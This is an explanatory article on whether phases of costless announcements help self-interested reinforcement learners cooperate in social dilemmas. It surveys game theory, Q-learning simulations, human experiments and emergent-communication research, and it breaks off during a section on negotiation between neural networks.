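# Can a phase of announced intentions turn defection into cooperation among self-interested learners?

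## The question, the games and the learners

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more. When two such programs learn side by side, each adjusting its behaviour only to raise its own reward, they often end up earning less than they both could. For example, two learners that can each cooperate or defect in every round of a game may settle on defecting, which earns them 1 point each per round, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated. Neither gains by switching alone, so both keep defecting. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which all agents do better if all cooperate, but each has a reason to defect, either because defecting earns it more or because cooperating is risky if others defect.

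In the announcement phase, each learner states what it is going to do before it acts. These statements are not binding and do not change the payoffs; game theorists call such messages cheap talk. After a while, the messages stop and the pair returns to ordinary learning, in which each learns from its own game rewards, with no message channel, added reward or special training rule. The question is whether the learners end up behaving differently from how they began.

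Self-interested training can easily lead to defection, even in language models, which start out fairly cooperative. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families by standard reinforcement learning in a repeated dilemma. All the models began with rewards above the level for mutual defection and drifted down towards it. Communication did not prevent selfish play in a second game, where each player privately learns how much it values some coins, sends one message and then proposes a split. The trained agents reported their private information honestly and then asked for all the coins. They earned 27.5 points a round, against 49.9 for agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards. However, those messages were mostly about private information, and announcing intended actions might work differently.

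### Two games

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt are both social dilemmas, but announcements play very different roles in them. Each cell of the table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma: other cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma: other defects | Stag hunt: other cooperates | Stag hunt: other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
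| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma uses the payoffs from the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between computer strategies. Their standard names are T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so it strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other agent does. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

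Knowing the other's move doesn't help a player choose in this game, because defecting earns more either way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Expecting cooperation even slightly increases the gain from defecting. If the other cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 1 + 4p on average and cooperating earns 3p, so defecting earns 1 + p more. That gain rises from 1 point when a player expects defection to 2 points when it fully believes a promise of cooperation.

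The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both players prefer the cooperative one. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 1 + 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above 50%. This threshold depends on the payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting the stag is better only when p is above 75%.

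*Fairness over Equality* (2026) distinguishes the two games by what drives defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both greed (T exceeds R) and fear (P exceeds S) do, while in the stag hunt only fear does. A message that the receiver believes can remove the fear by changing what the receiver expects, but not the greed. Even in the stag hunt, though, the receiver may not have good reason to believe a message that has no direct effect on payoffs.

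The games so far are one-shot, meaning the players meet only once. If a game is repeated, each player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Grim trigger is a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Suppose a point next round is worth a fraction γ of a point now. Two grim-trigger players get 3 points each in every round, while a player who defects against grim trigger gets 5 points once and 1 point a round afterwards. Defecting therefore gains nothing if γ is at least one half. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the general result, known as the folk theorem, that repeated games allow a vast variety of equilibria, and these include permanent defection as well as cooperation.

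With γ at 0.9, two grim-trigger players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma collect 30 points each over the whole game, and two permanent defectors collect 10 each. If one of each kind meet, the defector collects 14 and the grim-trigger player 9. These four totals make a stag hunt, so a player's best choice in the repeated game can also depend on what they expect the other to do, provided that the players can remember earlier rounds. Even then, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) calls the cooperative equilibria notoriously hard to reach by self-interested reward maximisation.

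### Q-learning, and a short run by hand

Q-learning is one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms, and it needs no knowledge of the payoff table. The learner keeps a number for each move, Q(C) for cooperating and Q(D) for defecting, which estimates what the move is worth. In each round it picks the move with the higher estimate, except that with a small probability ε it picks at random, so that it goes on experimenting. (This is the ε-greedy rule.) It then receives a reward r and corrects the estimate for the move it has just made, leaving the other alone:

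new Q(move) = old Q(move) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next round) − old Q(move)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction, and γ again sets how much the future counts. A learner with memory keeps a separate pair of estimates for each situation it can tell apart, such as the four possible results of the previous round. A learner without memory keeps only one pair. For this learner, Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, drops the future term, so each update moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received.

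Two such learners are independent in the sense used in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017): each treats the other as part of its environment and does not reason about how the other learns. Q-learning provably finds the best behaviour for a single learner under suitable conditions. With several learners that guarantee is in doubt because, as *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains, every improvement by one changes the environment of the rest.

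This example uses α = 0.75, which makes learning much faster than usual but keeps the sums short. Learners A and B start by cooperating, and both value cooperation at 3 and defection at 1. In round 1, A happens to experiment.

| Round | Moves (A, B) | Rewards (A, B) | A's Q(C), Q(D) | B's Q(C), Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| 1 | D, C | 5, 0 | 3, 4 | 0.75, 1 |
| 2 | D, D | 1, 1 | 3, 1.75 | 0.75, 1 |
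| 3 | C, D | 0, 5 | 0.75, 1.75 | 0.75, 4 |
| 4 | D, D | 1, 1 | 0.75, 1.19 | 0.75, 1.75 |

One experiment is enough to make both learners defect from round 4 on. Their estimates for defection then fall towards 1, while their estimates for cooperation stay at 0.75 because neither cooperates any more. If one learner tries cooperating while the other defects, it earns 0 and its estimate for cooperation drops to 0.19. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes the same trap, in which occasional experiments against a player that mostly defects only confirm that defecting is best.

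The pair escapes mutual defection only when both try cooperation in the same round. Each then earns 3, both estimates for cooperation rise to about 2.4, and the pair cooperates again. With ε at 0.1, each learner departs from its preferred move in 5% of rounds, so both do so together about once in 400 rounds. A lone departure, which is enough to end cooperation, happens about once in ten rounds. Dolgopolov proved more generally that as departures become rarer, memoryless ε-greedy learners end in defection whatever their learning rate, because it takes two simultaneous departures to leave mutual defection but only one to leave cooperation.

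However, the result depends on the details of the learner. Under softmax, a rule that tries a move less often the worse it looks, fast learners can end up cooperating in some Prisoner's Dilemmas. The 5, 3, 1, 0 game is on the border of Dolgopolov's condition. In that game, either outcome can persist if α is at least one third, and defection wins if α is lower.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a stranger exception among memoryless ε-greedy learners. In their game, two players may each put two dollars into a pot, which grows by some factor between 1 and 2 before they share it equally. With a low growth factor, the learners settled on defection. With a high one, they moved in and out of cooperation in irregular cycles and cooperated much of the time. The table above shows a possible reason. After round 2, A returned to cooperation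 because it still valued it at 3, having not tried it since both learners had cooperated. B's estimate had already collapsed. When corrections are small and experiments rare, both learners can keep the old, high estimate and return to cooperation together. This does not contradict Dolgopolov's theorem, which lets experiments die out, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza hold the rate of experiments fixed and shrink the corrections. Their threshold also does not carry over directly to the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, because in their game defecting gains the same amount against either move.

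Memory also affects whether Q-learners cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, gave Q-learners a memory of one round and let them experiment indefinitely. Three equilibria are then possible: both players always defect, both play grim trigger, or both play "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates after any round in which the two players made the same move and otherwise defects. For some payoffs and settings, the learners spend more time playing the cooperative strategies than always defecting. However, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learners with people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that the algorithms tended to cooperate less, particularly where cooperation was risky.

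Independent learners therefore often end up in mutual defection, but not always. To credit announcements with a rise in cooperation, we need to know how much the same learners would have cooperated without them.

### A stage in every round, or a phase that ends

An announcement stage is a step within each round in which the agents state an intention and see each other's statements before acting. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) uses a simple one. Each player can send a cooperative signal without reducing its payoff, or stay silent, and then cooperates or defects based on what the other sent. A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do after a signal and what to do after silence, so there are eight strategies, including one that always signals cooperation and always defects.

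An announcement phase is a limited period of training or play in which learners can announce their intentions, followed by a period in which they can't. For example, two learners might play 10,000 rounds with an announcement stage in each, then another 10,000 with none. Many experiments include an announcement stage but no announcement phase, because they allow announcements until the end, so they cannot show what would happen if announcements stopped.

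It is easy to run three claims together here:

- Talk helps while it lasts. Learners with an announcement stage cooperate more than learners without one, for as long as the stage is there.
- The effect survives the removal of talk. Learners that have been through an announcement phase go on cooperating more than learners that spent the same time in ordinary learning.
- Talk helps only agents with some added motive. Agents that care about nothing except the game's payoffs get little or nothing from it.

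High cooperation during the phase is weak evidence that the effect will survive. The learners may be cooperating in response to the messages, in which case nothing would sustain the cooperation once the messages stop. All a phase can leave the memoryless learner above is a pair of estimates, and these matter only if ordinary learning leads from them to cooperation (if they lie in its basin of attraction). It is also essential to compare any cooperation after the phase with that of learners that never talked, because in one set of simulations in *Learned Collusion*, Q-learners left mutual defection fairly often over 10,000 rounds without announcements.

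Testing the claim about motives requires a wider comparison, between agents with and without the motive, each with and without messages. Otherwise we can't rule out that the motive produced the cooperation by itself and the announcements had no effect.

### What an added motive is

An intrinsic motivation is a reward built into the agent and added to what the game pays:

total reward = game reward + w × intrinsic reward

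The weight w sets how much the motive counts. Suppose an agent dislikes unequal outcomes and loses half a point of reward for every point of difference between the two players' payoffs. Exploiting a cooperator still pays 5 in the game, but the agent's reward is only 2.5, less than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation. The reward for being exploited falls from 0 to −2.5. If both players have this motive, the rewards they learn from form a stag hunt, although the game's payoffs are still those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

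*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) reward an agent for what it would earn against a copy of itself. The 2024 paper uses a weighted average of this reward and the game's payoff. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, this reward would be 3 for a cooperator and 1 for a defector. If it has more than half the weight, cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma left for an announcement to resolve. A dislike of inequality, however strong, doesn't have this effect in this game, because cooperating with a defector is still worse than defecting too.

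An agent with such a motive is still self-interested in the sense that matters for learning, because it follows the same update rule and raises only its own total reward. The other player's payoff may enter that total, as it does for the agent that dislikes inequality, but the agent does not try to maximise the other player's payoff. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used simulated natural selection to shape the motives, which a designer would normally write by hand. An agent with an intrinsic motive is no longer selfish about the game's own points. It therefore makes sense to score cooperation in game points alone, since a designer can raise an agent's total reward at will by increasing the intrinsic bonus.

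## When a costless announcement is worth believing

### Free promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose that two players are about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each first sends a message and reads the other's, and then both move at the same time. A strategy now consists of a message and a rule that picks a move for every possible pair of messages. This gives the players many more strategies, but there is still no equilibrium in which either of them ever cooperates. The proof takes four steps:

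1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which player A sometimes cooperates after some pair of messages that the players do send.
2. Let A keep its message and the rest of its strategy, but always defect after that pair.
3. B moves without seeing A's move, so B behaves exactly as before. If B cooperates with probability q after that pair, defecting earns A 1 + q points more than cooperating did.
4. A therefore gains by changing its own strategy alone, so the supposed equilibrium was not one.

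The same argument applies to B. Both players defect and earn 1 point each, whatever they have promised.

Step 3 depends on the messages being cheap talk. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, compare cheap talk with conversation that reveals what the other player will really do. In their model, a player using the "nice" strategy cooperates only on learning that the other player is nice too. If players always learn each other's strategies, two nice players are in equilibrium, because if one switched to defecting, the other would learn of it and defect too, leaving the first with 1 instead of 3. Binding promises, the subject of a later section, also make one player's move depend on the other's real plan.

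The proof doesn't determine which messages the players send, which hardly matters in this game. But players can also ignore messages in games where talk could help them both. If the speaker's messages have nothing to do with its plans, the listener loses nothing by ignoring them, and if the listener ignores them, the speaker has no reason to make them informative. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain that every game with cheap talk has one. In the stag hunt, for example, two players can exchange meaningless messages and defect, although they would each earn 4 instead of 1 if they made and believed promises to cooperate.

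Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. In their account, listeners first understand a message in its ordinary meaning, then decide whether to believe it by asking why the speaker would want them to.

### Two tests for a promise

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests that such a listener could apply:

- An announcement is **self-committing** if, once the listener believes it and responds in its own interest, the speaker wants to do as announced.
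- An announcement is **self-signalling** if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then.

The table applies both tests to "I will cooperate". The first two games are the ones used so far. The third is the stag hunt in which a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and the fourth is an example by the game theorist Robert Aumann.

| Game | Speaker's payoff if the other cooperates: keeps promise / breaks it | Payoff of a speaker who defects: other cooperates / other defects | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
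|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 / 5 | 5 / 1 | No | No |
| Stag hunt | 4 / 3 | 3 / 1 | Yes | No |
| Stag hunt with a safe hare | 4 / 3 | 3 / 3 | Yes | Yes, just |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 9 / 8 | 8 / 7 | Yes | No |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. The speaker would rather break it, and a speaker who plans to defect still wants the other player to cooperate. Even a listener who believed the promise would defect.

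In the stag hunt, a speaker who expects the listener to believe a promise to cooperate does best by keeping it. But a speaker who has decided to defect also wants the listener to believe that promise, because defecting earns 3 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Neither speaker has any reason to announce "I will defect". In the version with the safe hare, a speaker who plans to defect earns 3 whatever the listener does, so it gains nothing by lying.

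### Aumann's objection and the replies to it

Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise that isn't self-signalling should have no effect, even if it is self-committing. In his example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Hunting stag is the better choice only if a hunter is more than 87.5% sure that the other will too.

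Suppose that 60% of hunters plan to hunt stag. The other 40% will also promise to hunt stag, because they get 8 if their partner believes them and hunts stag, but only 7 if their partner hunts rabbits. Since everyone makes the same promise, hearing it leaves the listener's estimate at 60%, and the listener should hunt rabbits. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the listener needs to be only 50% sure that its partner will hunt stag, so at 60% it would cooperate with or without the promise.

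The objection carries over to repeated games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, a permanent defector collects 14 points from a grim-trigger player and 10 from another defector, so it gains if its partner believes its false promise to play grim trigger. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms that invite each other to cut output and raise prices. They add that the invitation would be self-signalling if the punishment for cheating left the cheat worse off than if cooperation had never begun. Here the punishment would have to hold the cheat to less than 5 points over all the later rounds, instead of the 9 it gets under grim trigger.

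Farrell and Rabin see the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help considerably in getting the hunters to choose stag. One reason, which Farrell gave in 1988, depends on whether the speaker chooses before or after it speaks. If it has already chosen rabbits, it has good reason to lie. But if it promises to hunt stag before choosing, it can expect the listener to believe it, which makes hunting stag its own best choice.

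Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, formalize Farrell's intuition. Their listener believes a message whenever the whole set of messages the speaker could have sent can be truthful and believed together. If the speaker has not yet chosen, "stag" and "rabbits" meet this condition, because the speaker wants to carry out either one once the listener believes it. The speaker then prefers to announce stag, and both hunt stag. If the speaker has already chosen, someone who had picked rabbits would still say "stag", so the listener has no grounds to believe either message and talk rules nothing out. The model assumes a listener who is willing to believe, however, and Aumann's listener is not.

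Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, instead derive trust from doubts about how carefully other people think. They assume that players tell the truth when lying would gain them nothing, and sort them by how many steps ahead they reason:

- Level 0 moves at random and announces its move honestly.
- Level 1 thinks it faces level 0. As a listener it believes what it hears. As a speaker in Aumann's game it expects a random reply, so it hunts rabbits (worth 7.5 on average, against 4.5 for stag) and says so.
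- Level 2 thinks it faces level 1. As a speaker it expects the listener to believe it, so it announces stag and hunts stag. As a listener it expects to hear "rabbits". If it hears "stag", it concludes that the speaker must be at level 0 and therefore honest, and hunts stag too.

In Ellingsen and Östling's model, two players who each reason at least two steps ahead both hunt the stag after one promises to. The listener trusts the promise because it underestimates how far ahead the speaker reasons. The model is meant for inexperienced players, and it is less clear why players who had watched many promises fail would keep trusting new ones.

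### What people do

Experiments have tested Aumann's objection directly. The table gives the percentage of pairs that reached the better equilibrium in four of them.

| Experiment | Does a defector gain if the other believes its promise? | No messages | One player announces | Both announce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues (1992) | No | 0 | 53 | 90 |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | No | 2 | – | 70 |
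| Clark and colleagues, second game | Yes | 5.5 | – | 18.5 |
| Charness | Yes | 16 | 86 | – |

The best evidence for Aumann comes from *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), which compared two games that differed only in their payoffs. In both games, players earned 1,000 points each if both cooperated, and a player who cooperated alone earned 0. In the first game, a defector earned 800 whatever the other player did. In the second, a defector earned 900 against a cooperator and 700 against another defector. Players promised to cooperate about equally often in the two games, over 80% of the time. When both players promised, both kept their word 93% of the time in the first game and 25% in the second.

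Announcements raised cooperation in the second game, but they also led more people to cooperate while their partner defected. Pairs made mismatched moves 47% of the time with messages and 27% without. These rates imply average earnings of about 638 points a round with messages and 649 without, so the messages did not help players earn more.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reached nearly the opposite result. One player in each pair wrote down an intended move, the other read it, and then both moved. Speakers promised to cooperate 95% of the time, and both players then cooperated in almost 90% of cases. Charness also tested Farrell's point about order by having some speakers fill in their move before writing the message. In the game used for this test, players reached the better equilibrium 88% of the time when the message came first, 38% when the move came first and 13% without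 messages. When the move came first, results varied widely among the six groups. Two cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

The two experiments differed in who spoke, whether people wrote on paper or typed, and where they took place. Charness reran Clark and colleagues' second game with one speaker, and 84% of pairs reached the better equilibrium, so the payoffs alone do not explain the gap. One speaker may do better than two in such games. Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, compared the two directly and found mutual cooperation in 20% of pairs without messages, 90% with one speaker and 51% with two. When both spoke, 62% of pairs agreed in their messages to cooperate, and people cooperated only if they had agreed. But Cooper and colleagues had found that two speakers did much better than one, so it is still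 unclear whether one speaker is better.

Agranov also changed the game so that only one of the two players gained from reaching the better equilibrium. Mutual cooperation then rose from 2% to just 27% with one speaker and 28% with two. The increase was smaller mainly because people proposed cooperation far less often, and talk can only help players choose an outcome they want to propose.

In theory, promises should not work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a control test by Charness fits that prediction well. Speakers promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only 10% of all moves were cooperative. Other experiments have found much larger effects. David Sally's combined analysis of 37 experiments, cited by Bachi and colleagues, found that communication raised cooperation by roughly 40%. Bachi and colleagues also describe experiments in which people talked for half an hour before playing, a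 far richer exchange than one written line. Farrell and Rabin suggest that people who play for moderate stakes often act as if they cared about more than the money, and so each wants to cooperate if the other does. Such players face something closer to a stag hunt, even though the monetary payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström, in *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, likewise found that messages affected beliefs and behaviour even in games that rational players could solve without talking, and that people used them to deceive as well as to coordinate.

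### Explaining a move that went wrong

In a repeated game, a stated intention can also help after the move. If moves are sometimes changed by accident, a player who sees a defection can't tell whether the other meant it. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) studied this with 312 people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. Each chosen move had a 1/8 chance of turning into its opposite, and players saw only their partner's resulting move.

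In half of the sessions, players also had to send one of two messages, which amounted to "I chose to cooperate" and "I chose to defect". The messages always arrived correctly, but partners saw them only after making their own choices for that round, so the messages could affect only later rounds.

Misfires of this kind are very damaging to strict strategies. Even if both players mean to cooperate, there is a 23% chance in each round that at least one defects by accident. Two grim-trigger players would have their first accident after a little over four rounds on average, and then defect for the rest of the game. If they could tell which defections were accidental, they could overlook them.

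Arechar and colleagues used two sets of payoffs, in which cooperating gave the partner either 2 or 1.5 times what it cost the player. With the higher return, grim trigger is an equilibrium despite the misfires, although a player who expects half of the others to play it and half to always defect does better by defecting. With the lower return, grim trigger and similar strategies can't support cooperation unless players can see each other's intentions. The messages add no new equilibria of the usual kinds in either case.

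| Return on cooperation | Percentage choosing to cooperate | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First round | 47 | 60 |
| 2 | All rounds | 33 | 44 |
| 1.5 | First round | 39 | 28 |
| 1.5 | All rounds | 25 | 21 |

Messages raised cooperation when the return was high but seem to have lowered it when the return was low. The evidence for the drop is weaker. In the first round, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and over all rounds it could easily be chance. Arechar and colleagues suggest that the messages may have made players more suspicious of one another in the low-return game.

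In the high-return game, 78% of messages were true, compared with 68% in the low-return game. But in nearly all the lies, a player had deliberately defected and claimed to have cooperated. Even in the high-return game, only 24% of the defections accompanied by this claim were accidents.

People still gave the excuse some weight, but they checked it against the partner's record, so a false excuse worked about once. In the high-return game, if the partner had cooperated and said so in one round, then defected and gave the excuse in the next, people cooperated 52% of the time. They cooperated 29% of the time if the partner admitted to the defection instead, and 16% of the time after two excused defections in a row.

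With the high return, players who usually opened with honest cooperation earned 0.95 points a round, against 0.85 for everyone else. With the low return, those who usually opened by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned 0.43, against 0.24 for the rest. Lying could also do well in the high-return game. Arechar and colleagues simulated matches between the strategies they had identified and estimated that always defecting while claiming to have cooperated would earn 1.09 points a round, compared with 1.14 for the two most common cooperative strategies and 0.68 for always defecting openly. Only about 6% of players were consistent liars, perhaps because people dislike lying. A learner that responds only to reward has no such dislike, and the estimated advantage of honesty is only 0.05 points a round.

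### What to expect from learners

The theory predicts that announcements can help self-interested learners choose between a game's existing stable outcomes, but can't create a new one on their own. Memoryless learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma should therefore return to defection if the message channel is the only change. A listener may cooperate for a while because it has not yet learned that promises are false, but each broken promise gives it a reward of 0 and makes it less likely to cooperate.

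Talk has better prospects where mutual cooperation is already stable, as it is in the stag hunt and can be in repeated games between players with memory. An added motive can also make cooperation stable, such as the dislike of unequal outcomes that turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt in the previous section. With the half-point penalty used there, cooperating is the better choice for a player who is more than 87.5% sure that the other will cooperate, the same threshold as in Aumann's game. A promise to cooperate then becomes self-committing, but a player who plans to defect would still gain from being believed, so talk can work but isn't guaranteed to.

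Whether an outcome is stable for learners depends on their learning rule, so stability and equilibrium do not always coincide. For instance, fast softmax learners can settle on cooperation in some one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Announcements might steer such a pair towards cooperation, even though the proof at the start of this section rules this out for players who always choose their best reply.

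The experiments with people also relied on a shared language, so everyone knew what "I intend to cooperate" meant before the first round. Two new Q-learners have only symbols with no agreed meaning, so they naturally start by babbling and have to learn to use messages before they can learn whether the messages are reliable.

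## How reward-seeking learners come to use messages, or ignore them

Two new learners with a message channel start out sending messages that carry no information, and neither gains by being the first to send informative messages or the first to heed them.

In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a pair might still begin to communicate. Suppose that learner A sends one of two meaningless symbols, X or Y, before both players move, and that A cooperates half the time. Learner B keeps a separate pair of estimates, Q(C) and Q(D), for each symbol. At first A picks symbols at random, so B's estimates are about the same for both. B therefore responds to both in the same way, and A earns the same with either. Then, by chance, A cooperates 60% of the time after X and 40% of the time after Y. After X, B earns 2.4 on average by cooperating and 2.2 by defecting. After Y, it earns 1.6 by cooperating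 and 1.8 by defecting. B begins to cooperate after X and defect after Y, so A's choice of symbol now affects A's own payoff.

The outcome then depends on how A learns. If A chooses a move first and then a symbol, X is always the better symbol, because A gains from B's cooperation whichever move it has chosen. So A sends X every time, and B learns nothing from it. But if A learns a value for each combination of symbol and move, the best combination is X followed by cooperation, and A and B can settle on that. Farrell's distinction between speaking before and after choosing therefore applies here as a difference between learning rules.

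In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the process doesn't begin. After X, B would earn 1.8 by cooperating and 3.4 by defecting, so it learns to defect after both symbols. A therefore never has a reason to prefer one symbol over the other.

Learners that play the same game repeatedly may also have no need for messages. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of neural networks on games whose payoffs stayed the same in every round. The networks did not learn to communicate in any of these games. Where the players had some interests in common, each network settled on a single move, and its partner could adapt to that move without messages.

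### How to tell whether learners use messages

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where a sender's messages vary with what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a receiver's behaviour changes with the messages it gets. Either can occur without the other, so a learner can send very informative messages that its partner ignores.

A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the amount by which a message reduces uncertainty about the sender's next move:

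speaker consistency = Σ p(message, move) × log [ p(message, move) / (p(message) × p(move)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of message and move, and each p is the frequency observed in play. Suppose a sender uses two symbols equally often and cooperates 80% of the time after one and 20% of the time after the other. With logarithms to base 2, its speaker consistency is 0.28 bits. It would be 1 bit if the sender always cooperated after one symbol and always defected after the other. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) gives a broader version that measures how much information a message carries about everything the sender has seen and done so far.

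The measure captures how well a sender's messages predict its moves, whether or not the messages are honest. A sender that always does the opposite of what it announces scores as high as an honest one, provided both cooperate in half the rounds. A sender that promises to cooperate in every round scores 0, whether or not it keeps its promises, because a message that never varies can't help predict its moves. In the stag hunt example, the score could therefore be 0 even if talk succeeded completely.

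A high speaker consistency score can also mislead. In a second experiment, Lowe and colleagues drew new random payoffs for every round and showed both players the full table. Messages now predicted moves, and speaker consistency averaged 0.20 in games with two moves per player. But it was also 0.20 when the researchers replaced every message with a random symbol before the other player saw it, so the messages could not have been helping either player. The correlation arose because each network used the same internal layers to choose its message and its move. Those layers had learned to sort games by the move the network was about to make, and the messages followed the same pattern even when the researchers didn't train the message output. With separate networks for messages and moves, the score fell to 0.03.

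Instantaneous coordination measures listening by applying the same formula to one player's message and the other player's move. It can miss real listening. If the best reply to a truthful message depends on the payoffs, a good listener may cooperate after that message in one game and defect after it in the next, so the average shows no link. The measure can also show a link without any listening, because both players may be reacting to something they can both see.

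A better test is to change only the message and see whether the receiver's choice changes. Lowe and colleagues call this effect the causal influence of communication, and the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) treats a high value as the only reliable sign of listening. In Lowe and colleagues' random games, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of games with two moves per player and in 99.9% of games with eight. The players could already predict each other's moves from the payoffs, so the messages added little information.

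Cutting off the messages after training is a less reliable test of whether learners use them. Neural networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, such as a blank where a message used to be, even if the messages were useless. When an experiment ends an announcement phase, some of the change in behaviour may therefore just be a reaction to the blank.

### Private facts and conflicts of interest

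Most research on learned messages concerns private facts, such as what a player has seen or what it wants. In the standard model, by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, a sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, while the sender wants the receiver's choice to exceed it by a fixed amount, the bias. Changing the bias varies the conflict of interest gradually. With a bias of 0.2, a sender that sees 0.4 wants the receiver to choose 0.6, so it gains if the receiver believes it saw 0.6.

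With no bias, learning gets rid of babbling. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) paired a Q-learning sender with a receiver that always makes the best reply to the sender's current behaviour. Suppose a babbling sender happens to use one symbol slightly more often when the number is high. The receiver then picks a slightly higher number after that symbol, which makes the symbol more rewarding to send when the number is high and less rewarding when it is low. The sender therefore uses it more selectively, and the receiver responds more strongly. In simulations with 21 possible numbers, the pair always ended with at least 98% of the benefit of perfect communication, even when they started from babbling.

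Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, used learners on both sides. Their sender and receiver were memoryless softmax Q-learners, with six possible numbers and six symbols, and they ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. The pairs nearly always ended up at or very close to an equilibrium. The messages became less informative as the bias grew:

- They revealed the number perfectly only when the bias was close to zero.
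- With a bias between 0.1 and 0.3, the pairs reached the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one.
- Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium, and the messages became uninformative.

Self-interest alone doesn't stop simple learners from using cheap talk, even if their interests partly conflict. The learners also got closer to the best equilibrium when they reduced their experimenting more slowly.

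Calvano and colleagues got a different result when they added a bias to their own model. The sender never settled on a fixed code. For numbers below a certain cutoff, it kept switching to the symbols it had used for slightly higher numbers, so the receiver kept revising its interpretation of those symbols. Eventually the sender stopped using one symbol, the receiver came to treat it as uninformative, and the sender began using it again for numbers near the middle. Although the code kept changing, the messages gave the receiver more information than they would in the best equilibrium, and both players earned more. This result depends on the receiver keeping up with every change, and Calvano and colleagues expect less informative messages if the receiver learns more slowly than the sender.

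These results don't carry over to promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Crawford–Sobel game with a small bias, a sender that sees 0 and a sender that sees 1 want very different responses, so they have a reason to send different messages. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself, so it has no reason to send different messages for different plans.

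#### Bargaining over hidden values

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, report a well-known failure of cheap talk between selfish learners. Two neural networks had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each network had a private value for each item, from 0 to 10. If a cherry was worth 7 to one network and 3 to the other, they would earn more in total if the first got it, but neither could observe the other's values.

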